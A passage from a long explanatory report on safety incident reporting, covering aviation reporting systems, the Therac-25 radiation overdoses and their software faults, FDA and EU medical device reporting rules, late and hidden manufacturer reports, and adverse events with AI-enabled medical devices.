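The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which collects reports from charter companies' employees, faced the same problem when its monthly total fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. It suggested several explanations, including the season, better safety and lower participation. AIN (2025), a trade publication, suggested that lower participation could be the more likely explanation because other reporting systems remained busy. Yet the foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* describes the year's decline as an encouraging sign of effective safety measures, while saying that the foundation will watch for "Reporting Fatigue". The foundation helps companies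 improve their safety, so it has a reason to prefer that explanation, and a count of reports cannot show whether it is correct.

### Bird strikes, where researchers estimated the missing reports

Bird strikes are easier to count than misread clearances because they often leave a dead bird on the runway or a dent in the plane. Researchers can use this evidence to estimate how many strikes nobody reported to the FAA's voluntary database.

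In the 1990s, the FAA received reports of less than 20% of the wildlife strikes at three major American airports, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (1999). In a later study requested by the FAA, wildlife expert Richard Dolbeer estimated that people reported 42% of strikes between 2004 and 2008 and 47% between 2009 and 2013 (Avionics Today, 2015). That improvement would raise the number of reports by about 12% even if the number of strikes stayed the same.

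The effect over a longer period could be much larger. AIN (2015) gives 1,851 reported strikes for 1990 and 11,399 for 2013, about six times as many. If people reported 20% of strikes nationally in 1990 and 47% in 2013, the actual number of strikes rose to only about 2.6 times its 1990 level. This estimate is rough because three airports may not represent the whole country, but it suggests that better reporting accounted for much of the increase in reported strikes.

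Wildlife strikes that damage a plane are a better guide to danger because they are harder to ignore. Reports of damaging strikes peaked at 764 in 2000 and fell to 605 in 2013, while total reports kept rising. The FAA can also calculate strike rates because it knows how many planes take off and land. The FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025) records 14% more reported strikes in 2024 than in 2023, although aircraft movements rose by only 3% to 4%. At airports certified for passenger service, the rate of damaging strikes below 1,500 feet has been stable since 2000. The rate has risen at smaller airports, and at higher altitudes around the certified ones. The FAA can therefore see where the danger is growing, even though some strikes go unreported.

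Dolbeer concluded that the FAA did not need to make reporting mandatory, because it already received enough reports to track national trends. ASRS has no comparable check for most near misses. Flight recorders capture some of them, and airlines pool part of that data, but a recorder cannot show how a captain interpreted the words "cleared for approach".

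## The Therac-25 overdoses, 1985 to 1987

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients in the United States and Canada massive overdoses of radiation. Hospitals that owned one did not know what had already gone wrong elsewhere, much like TWA's pilots before the Dulles crash. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which was owned by the Canadian government, had heard about more of the cases than any hospital had. It told three of the four hospitals involved that such an overdose was impossible.

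The FDA examined the machine, but no independent body investigated the accidents the way the NTSB investigates a plane crash. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the case from FDA files, letters and lawsuit testimony. They could not get detailed information about how AECL developed its software, so they inferred much of it.

### The machine and its missing interlocks

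The Therac-25 fired a beam of electrons. For tumours near the skin, it used the electrons directly, and magnets spread the narrow beam over the treatment area. For deeper tumours, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, which passed through a filter that evened out their intensity. The filter absorbed so much of the radiation that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current as electron treatment.

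The magnets and the target sat on a turntable, which rotated to put the right equipment in the beam's path. A third position held a mirror and a light, so the operator could see where the beam would land before switching it on. The main hazard was that a full-strength beam could reach the patient while the turntable was in the wrong position.

The earlier Therac-20 had the same hazard, but it had protective hardware that did not depend on the computer. Separate circuits monitored the spreading of the electron beam and could stop the beam from turning on, and mechanical interlocks guarded against other unsafe settings. AECL left much of this hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead, so the same program moved the turntable and checked that it was in the right place.

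One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from the program for an even older machine, the Therac-6. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

### The 1983 safety analysis

In March 1983, AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works back through the failures that could cause it. The company assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any that remained from the analysis. It also assumed that only component failures, stray particles or electrical noise could cause computer errors.

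On that basis, AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, and the wrong mode at 4 in a billion. It did not justify either number. Both might conceivably be reasonable for random disturbances, but they exclude the kind of fault that later injured people.

AECL also listed as an assumption that software does not wear out. This is true, but it does not justify leaving out errors that were in the program from the start.

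One Therac-25 operator testified that her instructors had told her about "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. She had stopped paying much attention to error messages because the machine produced so many. Some showed only the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, and the operator's manual did not explain the numbers. After many of these errors, the machine paused and the operator could continue by pressing the "P" key, up to five times in a row. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 such interruptions on some days.

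### The first three overdoses

A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a single treatment is typically about 200 rads. A dose of 500 rads to the whole body would kill about half the people who received it. The Therac-25 concentrated far larger doses on small areas.

| Date | Hospital | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Kennestone, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
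| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer in November; would have needed a hip replacement |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Skin grafts, minor disability |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died five months later |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in AECL's tests | Died three weeks later |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications; already had terminal cancer |

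The patient at Kennestone felt a red-hot sensation and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician said that was impossible. Tim Still, the hospital's physicist, called AECL to ask whether the machine could fire its electron beam without spreading it, and three days later the company's engineers told him it could not. About two weeks after the treatment, Still noticed a red patch on the patient's back that matched the one on her chest, as if the burn had gone through her. The hospital had no printed record of the treatment because the machine's printout was disabled.

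Still also told colleagues and a professional organisation. According to *Fatal Dose* (Rose, 1994), AECL then telephoned him to warn that such talk was libel unless he had proof. This is Still's own account of the call, but the allegation is serious because he was the only person outside the company asking the right question.

AECL later told the FDA that it had not known of the patient's injury until it received her lawsuit in March 1986, although Still had asked "some rather odd questions". Leveson and Turner date the lawsuit to 13 November 1985 and conclude that some AECL managers must have known by then. As far as they could determine, nobody reported the case to the FDA until after the overdoses in Tyler, and the other hospitals heard nothing about it.

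In Hamilton, seven weeks after Kennestone, the machine stopped five seconds into a woman's treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed "P" to retry four times before the machine locked. A technician found nothing wrong, and staff treated six more patients that day. The woman had felt a tingling shock in her hip, and she came back three days later with pain and swelling.

This time AECL did investigate. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault, but they suspected one of the three switches that reported the turntable's position to the computer. They wired in the suspected errors and found that one bad switch could give an ambiguous reading. AECL changed the switches and the related software, and told hospitals that the new design was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Yet in its final report to the FDA, the company acknowledged that it could not be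 sure of the cause.

A corrective action needs to be checked, but AECL had no way to check whether the new switches prevented overdoses. Its engineers had never reproduced an overdose with the old switches, so the absence of one with the new switches did not show that the change had worked.

AECL told the FDA, the Canadian radiation regulator and the other users that there was a problem. Its letter to American users asked them to check the turntable's position by eye, but did not mention that a patient had been hurt. The Hamilton clinic hired a consultant, who recommended a sensor that would measure the turntable's position independently of the computer. The Canadian regulator asked for the same sensor in November 1985. It also wanted a wrong dose rate to force a full reset, so that operators could not simply press "P". AECL did not install the sensor, and instead of requiring a full reset,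 it only cut the number of retries from five to three.

The machine in Yakima already had the new switches when a patient there developed striped red marks on her hip in December. The staff ruled out her chemotherapy as the cause. They also X-rayed the heating pad she slept with, but its wires did not match the stripes. In January they wrote to AECL, which sent back two pages of technical reasons why its machine could not have been responsible. The company added that apparently neither she nor anyone else had been injured in this way before, although it knew about the Hamilton overdose, which had also injured a woman's hip.

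The hospital stopped looking for the cause and recorded it as unknown. Its physicist later explained that the staff had not suspected an overdose because AECL had claimed the machine was now 100,000 times safer. The company could not support that figure.

AECL ended its letter by saying that its Hazards Committee had been told of the case, as was normal practice. The committee was evidently not enough, because FDA investigators later commented that the company had no mechanism for following up suspected accidents.

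### The timing fault at Tyler

On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler was entering a prescription for electron treatment. She typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, moved the cursor up, changed it to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen. The machine displayed "beam ready". When she turned the beam on, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose reading of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested, and she pressed "P" to proceed.

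The patient was alone in a shielded room. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the operator did not know that he had felt a violent shock and was getting off the table. She fired the beam again, and he had to pound on the door to get her attention.

Two AECL engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, said AECL's staff told him they knew of no overdoses with the Therac-25. They suggested an electric shock as the cause. An independent engineering firm found no electrical fault, and the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April.

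Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient and again got Malfunction 54. Hager took the machine out of use and worked with her to repeat what she had done. Rose describes them typing the prescription over and over for hours after everyone else had left for the weekend. They eventually found that the error appeared only when the edit was fast, and Hager wrote out the steps in *How to Produce a Malfunction 54*. AECL's engineers still could not reproduce the fault until he told them to type faster.

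Several parts of the program were running at the same time, and they fell out of step as follows:

1. The operator entered "x" and reached the bottom line of the screen. The program began setting up an X-ray beam, which included adjusting a series of magnets and took about eight seconds.
2. Within those eight seconds, she went back, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom line.
3. The part of the program that controlled the turntable read the change and put the turntable in the electron position.
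4. The part that set up the beam was supposed to notice edits while it waited for the magnets. Because of a programming error, it stopped looking after the first magnet, so it missed the change and kept the X-ray settings.
5. No part of the program compared the beam's settings with the turntable's position.

The patient therefore received a beam strong enough for X-ray treatment through equipment meant for electrons, while the screen showed what the operator had typed. The radiation also overwhelmed the dose detectors, which is why they gave such a low reading. An AECL technician later testified that the message meant the dose was either too high or too low. Leveson's *Medical Devices* adds that AECL had expected only its own developers to see such messages.

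Operators typed prescriptions faster with practice, which made the accident more likely. An engineer working carefully through a test would probably have typed too slowly to trigger it.

### The same fault in the Therac-20

After the Tyler overdoses, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, wondered whether the Therac-20 he used to train students could fail in the same way. Whenever a new class arrived, the machine blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers, sometimes three times in a week, and then the trouble stopped for months. Borger found that students were editing the settings in unusual ways and that some sequences triggered the same software fault as in Tyler. The Therac-20's protective circuits had kept the beam off each time.

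Each blown fuse was a near miss, but it looked like an electrical nuisance. The interlocks that protected patients also hid the software fault. AECL could therefore have wrongly concluded from years of safe treatment on older machines that the code was safe. Its quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 used some of the Therac-20's routines.

### The counter that rolled over at Yakima

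AECL was still negotiating its repairs with the FDA when the Yakima machine injured another patient. On 17 January 1987, an operator moved the turntable to the mirror position to line up a patient, then gave the "set" command to move it back for treatment. The screen displayed "beam ready", but the turntable had not moved.

The program should have caught this. While waiting for the operator to finish, it ran a set-up routine several hundred times, adding one to a counter on each pass. Another routine checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter occupied one byte, which can hold numbers from 0 to 255, so adding one to 255 returned it to 0, and the program skipped the check on every 256th pass.

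The operator happened to give the "set" command at that moment. The beam came on at full strength with the mirror in its path. The mirror position had no dose detector, so the screen displayed no dose, and when the machine paused the operator pressed "P". The patient had been due to receive 86 rads in total.

AECL repaired the fault by having the program set the counter to a fixed nonzero number on each pass, so it could never roll over. Rose states that the same fault caused the overdose in Hamilton and the earlier one in Yakima, but Leveson and Turner conclude that nobody can now determine which error caused the Hamilton overdose. They think software was probably responsible, and they quote an FDA official who suspected this fault.

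The independent turntable sensor, connected to an interlock, could have stopped the beam whenever the turntable was in the wrong place, whether a switch or the program was at fault. The consultant had recommended it 16 months before the 1987 overdose. Like an upper limit on an infusion pump, it would have controlled the hazard rather than one suspected cause.

### Where the reports went

The hospitals do not seem to have been reluctant to report, unlike pilots, who held back for fear of punishment. All four contacted AECL soon after they suspected something was wrong. The problem was that their reports went to a company that had built the machine, faced a lawsuit over it and wanted to sell more.

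American rules at the time required manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA, but hospitals had no such duty until Congress changed the law in 1990. A manufacturer convinced that its machine could not have burned a patient could easily conclude that it had nothing to report. The FDA first heard about the Tyler overdoses from the Texas health department and was well into its investigation before AECL's report arrived.

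It is hard to know how much AECL deceived others and how much it deceived itself. Its engineers did try to reproduce the faults, and because the company had excluded software errors from its safety analysis, it had little reason to look for them. Poor record-keeping could also explain why nobody connected Still's question with a later burn. But poor record-keeping is a much weaker explanation for what AECL told Yakima and Tyler, because the company had recalled the machine over the Hamilton overdose only months earlier. An unnamed source at the Tyler hospital told Rose that AECL's people had known the machine could hurt someone. At a later meeting with users, AECL's representative said the company did not want to spread rumours and had no policy of keeping things quiet.

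The company's motives made little difference to the hospitals. Each had seen a single strange injury and been told there were no others. If Yakima's staff had known about Kennestone and Hamilton, they would have had good reason to suspect the machine, even without understanding the software.

### How the users broke the pattern

After the early accidents, physicists at different hospitals began to telephone and write to one another. Hager then gave them their first way to make the machine fail on demand. AECL could no longer reply that an overdose was impossible, because its own engineers could now produce one.

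The company first responded on 15 April 1986 with a letter telling every user to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and cover the contacts with electrical tape. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or its dangers, declared the machine defective on 2 May and demanded a full corrective action plan.

That summer the users formed a group and met at a medical physics conference, where they complained about how little AECL told them. Some had already added their own safety hardware. Vancouver's clinic had installed an interlock that AECL called redundant, and before treating its first patient, a Toronto hospital had fitted a monitor to cut off excessive doses. In the group's newsletter, Still listed eight problems with the machine and asked whether its safety relied too much on software.

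After the 1987 overdose in Yakima, the FDA and the Canadian authorities had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment on the Therac-25, and the halt lasted until August. In March, users, regulators and AECL met in Toronto, and some of the physicists brought lawyers. They went through all six overdoses and, according to a Canadian regulator who took part, agreed in one day on what to do. AECL refused the users' request to see the program's source code. It claimed that two outside experts had reviewed the code, but it could not name them.

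The final plan included the independent turntable sensor, an interlock connected to the turntable's position, and a circuit that would shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. The FDA's review remained useful to the end. One reviewer noticed that AECL's test results for the Tyler repair appeared to show that the repair did not work. AECL explained that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly and agreed to repeat the tests.

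### Why the two bugs are not a sufficient explanation

Most early accounts blamed the overdoses only on software errors. Leveson and Turner consider this misleading, and their best evidence is the Therac-20. It contained the same software fault that killed two people in Tyler, but it injured nobody because it had hardware interlocks, which the Therac-25 lacked.

Repairing one fault also left the others in place. By February 1987, the FDA knew of two other dangerous features in the program. In one, a key that normally edited the prescription could start the beam if the operator pressed it at the wrong time. In the other, the program could replace a very low prescribed dose with a preset value without telling the operator. Leveson and Turner warn that "there is always another software bug", and that anyone who names software error as the cause is left with only two remedies, writing perfect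 software or using none. They prefer to examine everything that let a programming error reach a patient, including the missing interlocks, the unexplained messages, the 1983 analysis and the unanswered reports. Leveson later developed a method of investigation around this idea.

They also recommend that every company making hazardous equipment keep a hazard log and analyse incidents, as military contractors already had to. They argue that Still's first telephone call should have started an extensive investigation. A log entry for "beam on with turntable in the wrong position" could have linked his question to the injuries in Hamilton and Yakima, though a log would not have revealed the counter fault.

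In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) argues that engineers were still repeating many of these mistakes thirty years later. She points out that the case was unusual because in nearly all accidents involving software, the requirements are flawed and the program does what its designers specified. She is especially critical of numerical risk estimates. In every software-related accident she had investigated or read about, someone had used such an estimate to argue that the accident could not happen. However, accident reports are a biased sample because they leave out machines whose risk estimates were right. The Therac-25 case supports the narrower criticism that AECL and its customers kept trusting the estimates after patients had been burned.

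AECL's later safety analysis was better, though imperfect. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, the company assigned the same failure rate, 1 in 10,000 per hour, to every kind of software error. Leveson and Turner compare this to using one rate for every possible failure of a car. But AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the code. The consultant could not establish that the parts controlling the beam's energy and spread were reliable, so AECL added interlocks that did not depend on the computer.

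Ed Miller, who handled the case at the FDA, wrote in 1987 that the agency could not be certain it had found every software fault that might cause a wrong dose. He expected the new safety features to prevent a catastrophe even if the agency had missed some.

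## Incident reporting for medical devices since 1984

The FDA's first rule on reporting deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions took effect on 13 December 1984, less than six months before the first Therac-25 overdose. The rule applied to manufacturers and importers, and the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 extended the duty to hospitals, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting*. The current rules are in Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The agency receives more than two million reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*, and publishes them without the names of patients or hospitals in the MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database.

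Unlike pilots, who can report to NASA, device manufacturers report problems with their own products directly to their regulator.

### Who has to report, and when

FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out these duties:

| Reporter | Event | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 days |
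| Manufacturer | Event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or that the FDA has asked about | FDA | 5 working days |
| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 days |
| Importer | Malfunction, as above | Manufacturer | 30 days |
| Hospital | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

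Nursing homes and outpatient clinics have the same duties as hospitals, but doctors' offices have none. Doctors and patients can send reports voluntarily.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) sets a low threshold. A manufacturer must report once it has information that "reasonably suggests" its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, and that information can be somebody's opinion. A device counts as contributing even if the event resulted from user error or inadequate design. A death like the one at the Canadian cancer clinic would therefore have to be reported, even though the pump was working properly. The 30 days for reporting start when any employee learns of the event. Reporting is not an admission of fault, and the manufacturer can deny that its device was responsible.

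Under the main exception, a company need not report an event if it has information that would lead a qualified person, such as a doctor or biomedical engineer, to conclude that the device did not contribute to the event. Part 803 does not require that person to be independent of the company. A manufacturer as confident as AECL could still convince itself that it need not report, but it would have to keep its reasoning on file, where FDA inspectors could read it.

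Reporting near misses depends even more on goodwill. Suppose a pump registers 100 when a nurse types 10, and the nurse notices before starting it. Nobody has been hurt, so the hospital has no duty to tell anyone. The FDA hears about the fault only if the hospital volunteers a report, or if the hospital complains to the manufacturer and the manufacturer decides that its own product would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if the fault happened again.

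### From a complaint to a recall

A problem that someone does raise with the manufacturer should go through these steps:

1. **Complaint.** The manufacturer files every complaint about a device's quality, safety or performance, including spoken ones, and checks whether the event is reportable.
2. **Report.** If it is, the manufacturer sends the FDA an electronic report.
3. **Investigation.** The manufacturer must investigate each event and evaluate its cause, under eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*. It must also seek missing details from the hospital, explain any that it cannot get, and send a supplementary report if it learns more.
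4. **Corrective action.** The FDA's quality rules require manufacturers to remove the causes of problems and check that the changes worked. Since February 2026 those rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management.
5. **Recall.** A manufacturer that corrects or withdraws devices to reduce a risk to health must tell the FDA within 10 working days. A recall can simply mean a software update, with the device staying in the hospital.

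The manufacturer does most of this work. Records of the third step are patchy. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* examined 5.1 million reports from 2015 to 2019 and found that manufacturers had recorded an evaluation of the device in only 37% of them. In some of the other cases, the manufacturer may have relied on records to investigate because the hospital never returned the device.

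Manufacturers also start most recalls. The FDA can order one but rarely does, according to a report by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), described in CSPI's *The FDA rarely forces manufacturers to recall dangerous medical devices*. FDA employees told the GAO that they often could not read the progress reports companies send during a recall. Those reports give the number of customers notified and devices fixed, so without reading them the FDA has a hard time knowing whether the recall is working.

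### The European deadlines

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, gives manufacturers less time:

| Event | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 30 days | 10 days |
| Serious injury | 30 days | 15 days, or 10 if unexpected |
| Malfunction that could have caused serious harm | 30 days | 15 days |
| Serious threat to public health | 5 working days | 2 days |

European manufacturers report to national authorities and can send an incomplete report first to meet the deadline. They must also investigate, and tell the authority before doing any test that could alter the device and spoil later evidence about the cause. The regulation requires member states to encourage hospitals to report, but each country decides whether to make reporting mandatory for them.

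The European rules also require manufacturers to report trends. A manufacturer must tell the authorities about a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents if the rise could change the balance between the device's benefits and risks. The manufacturer must decide in advance how it will recognise such a rise, much as a team keeping a good hazard log writes down in advance how many harms it expects.

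### What recalls show about software

Most of the software failures in the FDA's analysis of 1990s recalls came from changes made after a product's first release. In *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software* (2001), Dolores Wallace and Richard Kuhn studied recalls over software failures that had not killed or injured anyone, to find out what triggered the faults. In the 109 cases with enough detail, nearly all the faults were triggered by a single condition or a combination of two, such as a particular drug at a particular flow rate.

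Testing every combination of settings is usually impossible. A pump with ten settings and four options for each has 4^10, or about a million, combinations. But each test covers many pairs of options, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover every pair. Such tests could have caught most of the faults Wallace and Kuhn examined. They would have caught the Therac-25's timing fault only if the testers had thought to treat typing speed as a setting.

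Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of Safety-Critical Computer Failures in Medical Devices*, found that computer failures caused almost 23% of the 5,294 recalls between 2006 and 2011. About 94% of those computer-related recalls carried a medium to high risk of severe harm to patients. Software accounted for about 8% of recalls in the FDA's earlier analysis, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the 23% includes faulty computer hardware.

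Individual reports are a worse source on software than recalls are. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found only 215 of 5.1 million reports under product codes for software that is itself a medical device. Software inside a pump or scanner comes under that device's code. A nurse who sees a pump deliver the wrong dose also cannot tell whether the software or a valve was at fault. By the time of a recall, the manufacturer has usually looked for the cause, though recalls leave out faults that the company missed or chose not to fix.

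### Events that hospitals do not report

Hospitals' own reporting systems miss most harm to patients. CEPR's *FDA Fails to Protect Americans from Medical Device Industry* cites a 2012 federal report, which estimated that these systems captured only 14% of the adverse events that a sample of Medicare patients experienced in October 2008. That figure covers every kind of harm, including infections and drug reactions, so the share for devices could be higher or lower.

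Surveys of health workers give some idea of how much underreporting there is for devices. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled results from about 5,000 people and found that 45% had come across an adverse event involving a device, but only 17% had ever reported one. The two percentages come from different sets of surveys whose results varied widely, so their ratio is rough. The surveys also counted people rather than events, so someone who had seen ten adverse events and reported one would count as having reported.

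A hospital that reports a serious injury normally sends the report only to the manufacturer. The FDA then depends on the manufacturer to forward it, and has sometimes agreed that such reports need not be made public.

### The summary reports that nobody else could read

Part 803 allows the FDA to exempt companies from filing a separate report for each event. Between 1997 and 2019, the agency let some manufacturers send batches of reports about well-known problems under a scheme called Alternative Summary Reporting. Most deaths could not be reported this way. The FDA did not publish the batches because, it says, their format was incompatible with MAUDE.

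By the time the agency ended the scheme in June 2019, the files held more than six million records. That March, KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* had revealed that they included more than 480,000 reports of injuries or malfunctions in 2017 alone. MAUDE gained about 940,000 device records for the same year, so a surgeon searching it could have missed roughly a third of the reports. In 2017 the FDA began requiring a public companion report with the total number of events in each batch, but the total left out the details a surgeon would want. More than 350,000 of the hidden reports concerned breast implants, according to ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*.

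An FDA spokeswoman confirmed to KFF Health News that the agency had created one related exemption, for companies contributing to patient registries, without public notice. In this case the regulator had chosen to withhold manufacturers' reports from others.

Publishing the files seems to have influenced manufacturers. Their later applications to the FDA included stronger safety features and larger technological advances, according to research covered in UCLA Anderson Review's *How Medical Device Makers Reacted to Publication of a Once-Secret Database*. Other changes in the industry could have contributed, but the result fits the evidence from American data-breach laws.

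Summary reporting also continued under other exemptions. Alyssa Zhou and colleagues found 6,308 summary reports in MAUDE from July 2019 to June 2025, covering 159,503 adverse events, according to HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026). High-risk devices accounted for 91% of those events. In 57% of the reports, the manufacturer identified no problem with the device or its use. In 423 reports, the manufacturer gave the number of events as one, which hid 11,902 others. Counting MAUDE records would therefore make some of the riskiest devices look safer than they are.

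### Late reports from manufacturers

In 2021 Philips recalled more than 15 million breathing machines because the foam that muffled their noise was breaking down. According to MedTech Dive, an investigation by ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette found that the company had accumulated thousands of adverse event reports before it notified the FDA. A manufacturer could delay passing on reports of a software fault in the same way.

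To see how common late reporting is, American researchers compared two dates on 4.4 million manufacturer reports from September 2019 to December 2022: when the company said it learned of the event, and when the FDA received the report. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives these results:

| Timing | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
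| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid dates | 685,094 | 15.5% |

About 600,000 reports were demonstrably late, or 16% of those with usable dates, including 1,004 reports of deaths. Two-thirds of the late reports took more than six months, so allowing an extra week or two would have made little difference. BMJ Group's announcement gave a total of more than 1.2 million late reports, but that included reports with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have arrived on time.

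The true number could be higher, because the manufacturer supplies the date from which the reporting deadline is counted. A company that left a complaint unread for a year might record the day somebody opened it. The researchers acknowledged that manufacturers may have misreported dates, and they could not tell why reports were late or whether the delays had hurt anyone.

Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. Manufacturers of high-risk devices were late with 22.4% of their reports, compared with 6.9% for manufacturers of low-risk devices. The researchers thought the results suggested that manufacturers can report on time and, according to MedTech Dive, recommended warning letters and follow-up enforcement. Because a few companies filed most of the late reports, the FDA could start with them.

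In Zhou's later study, 55% of the summary reports missed the 30-day deadline.

### A new database for the same reports

On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which is meant to replace seven databases, including MAUDE. The old systems cost about $37 million a year to run, and the agency expects to save about $120 million over five years. It planned to add medical devices to AEMS by the end of May. This seems to have been delayed, since the agency was still running MAUDE in July, and UA.News' *55% of US summary medical device reports filed late* described the transition as ongoing in October.

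If AEMS works for devices as it does for drugs, outsiders will find it much easier to search than MAUDE. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, expects AEMS to include reports back to 1986 and to draw graphs automatically, whereas MAUDE's search covers ten years and has no graphs. The FDA also plans to publish reports in real time instead of monthly.

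The Scientist's *The FDA's New Adverse Event Dashboard* criticises the agency for launching AEMS without seeking public comment first, and for giving users too little help understanding the data's limits. For example, AEMS has no figures on how many people use each product, and it cannot speed up reports that manufacturers have yet to send.

### AI-enabled devices

In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. By then TruDi had been on sale for about three years, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) found at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events after the change. At least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and in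 most of the cases TruDi allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed.

Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, denies there is credible evidence of a causal link. It argues that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. The rise from 8 reports to 100 could also be explained by surgeons using TruDi in about 12 times as many operations. Integra presumably knows better than the public how many operations there were, and that number would be more informative than a general denial.

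Reuters describes a 2025 research letter in which academics at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI-enabled devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. This could mean that testing before sale missed too much, though manufacturers may also watch a new kind of product more closely.

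*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices and found that manufacturers had recalled 40 of them a total of 113 times. Software problems, including wrong drug doses and scans sent to more than one patient, caused 75% of the recalls. Many of these problems could have occurred without any AI. Manufacturers had recalled 39% of the devices with reported adverse events, compared with 4% of the rest. The reports may have helped identify the dangerous devices, or the most widely used devices may attract more reports and scrutiny.

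Surprisingly few reports involve devices that use machine learning. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found just over 1,460 from 2015 to 2024, of which about 92% involved malfunctions and 7.8% injuries. The FDA had authorised 950 AI-enabled devices by August 2024, which means about one and a half reports per device over ten years. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions how well MAUDE captures the problems particular to these devices, so the low count may reflect missed problems rather than very safe devices.

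### When a wrong prediction is not a malfunction

Part 803 defines a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. This definition suits a pump that delivers the wrong dose but fits awkwardly with a program that its manufacturer expects to be wrong some of the time.

Suppose a program looks for bleeding on brain scans, and its manufacturer says it finds 95% of bleeds. When the program misses one, the manufacturer can reasonably argue that nothing malfunctioned, because it had said the program would miss 1 in 20. If a radiologist spots the bleed in time, there is no injury to report either. If the patient dies, the hospital and manufacturer must report the death even without a malfunction, because the program may have contributed. But someone must first connect the death to the program, and a radiologist who trusted its result may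 never learn that it was wrong.

The reporting form has a place for such errors. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers 903 devices, lists the problem codes that reporters used. One code, for results that differ from what was expected, appeared for 10 of the recalled devices. The difficulty comes earlier, when a hospital or manufacturer has to decide whether a wrong prediction is worth reporting.

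A gradual decline is even harder to see one report at a time. Suppose that after hospitals buy a new type of scanner, the program finds only 85% of bleeds. A small hospital that sees 20 bleeds a year would then expect three misses a year instead of one. Even if the program had not changed, three or more misses would happen by chance in about 8% of years, so the hospital would have little reason for alarm. Ten such hospitals would together see about 30 misses instead of 10, which would almost never happen by chance, but only someone with all their results could notice.

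The EU's duty to report trends is better suited to this problem, although it still relies on hospitals telling the manufacturer about the misses. An editorial published with the 2025 BMJ study argued for active surveillance, in which researchers look for problems in routine health records instead of waiting for reports. They could compare the brain-scan program's results with each patient's final diagnosis and find misses that nobody had recognised at the time.

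## Root-cause analysis, from Ariane 5 to the Boeing 737 MAX

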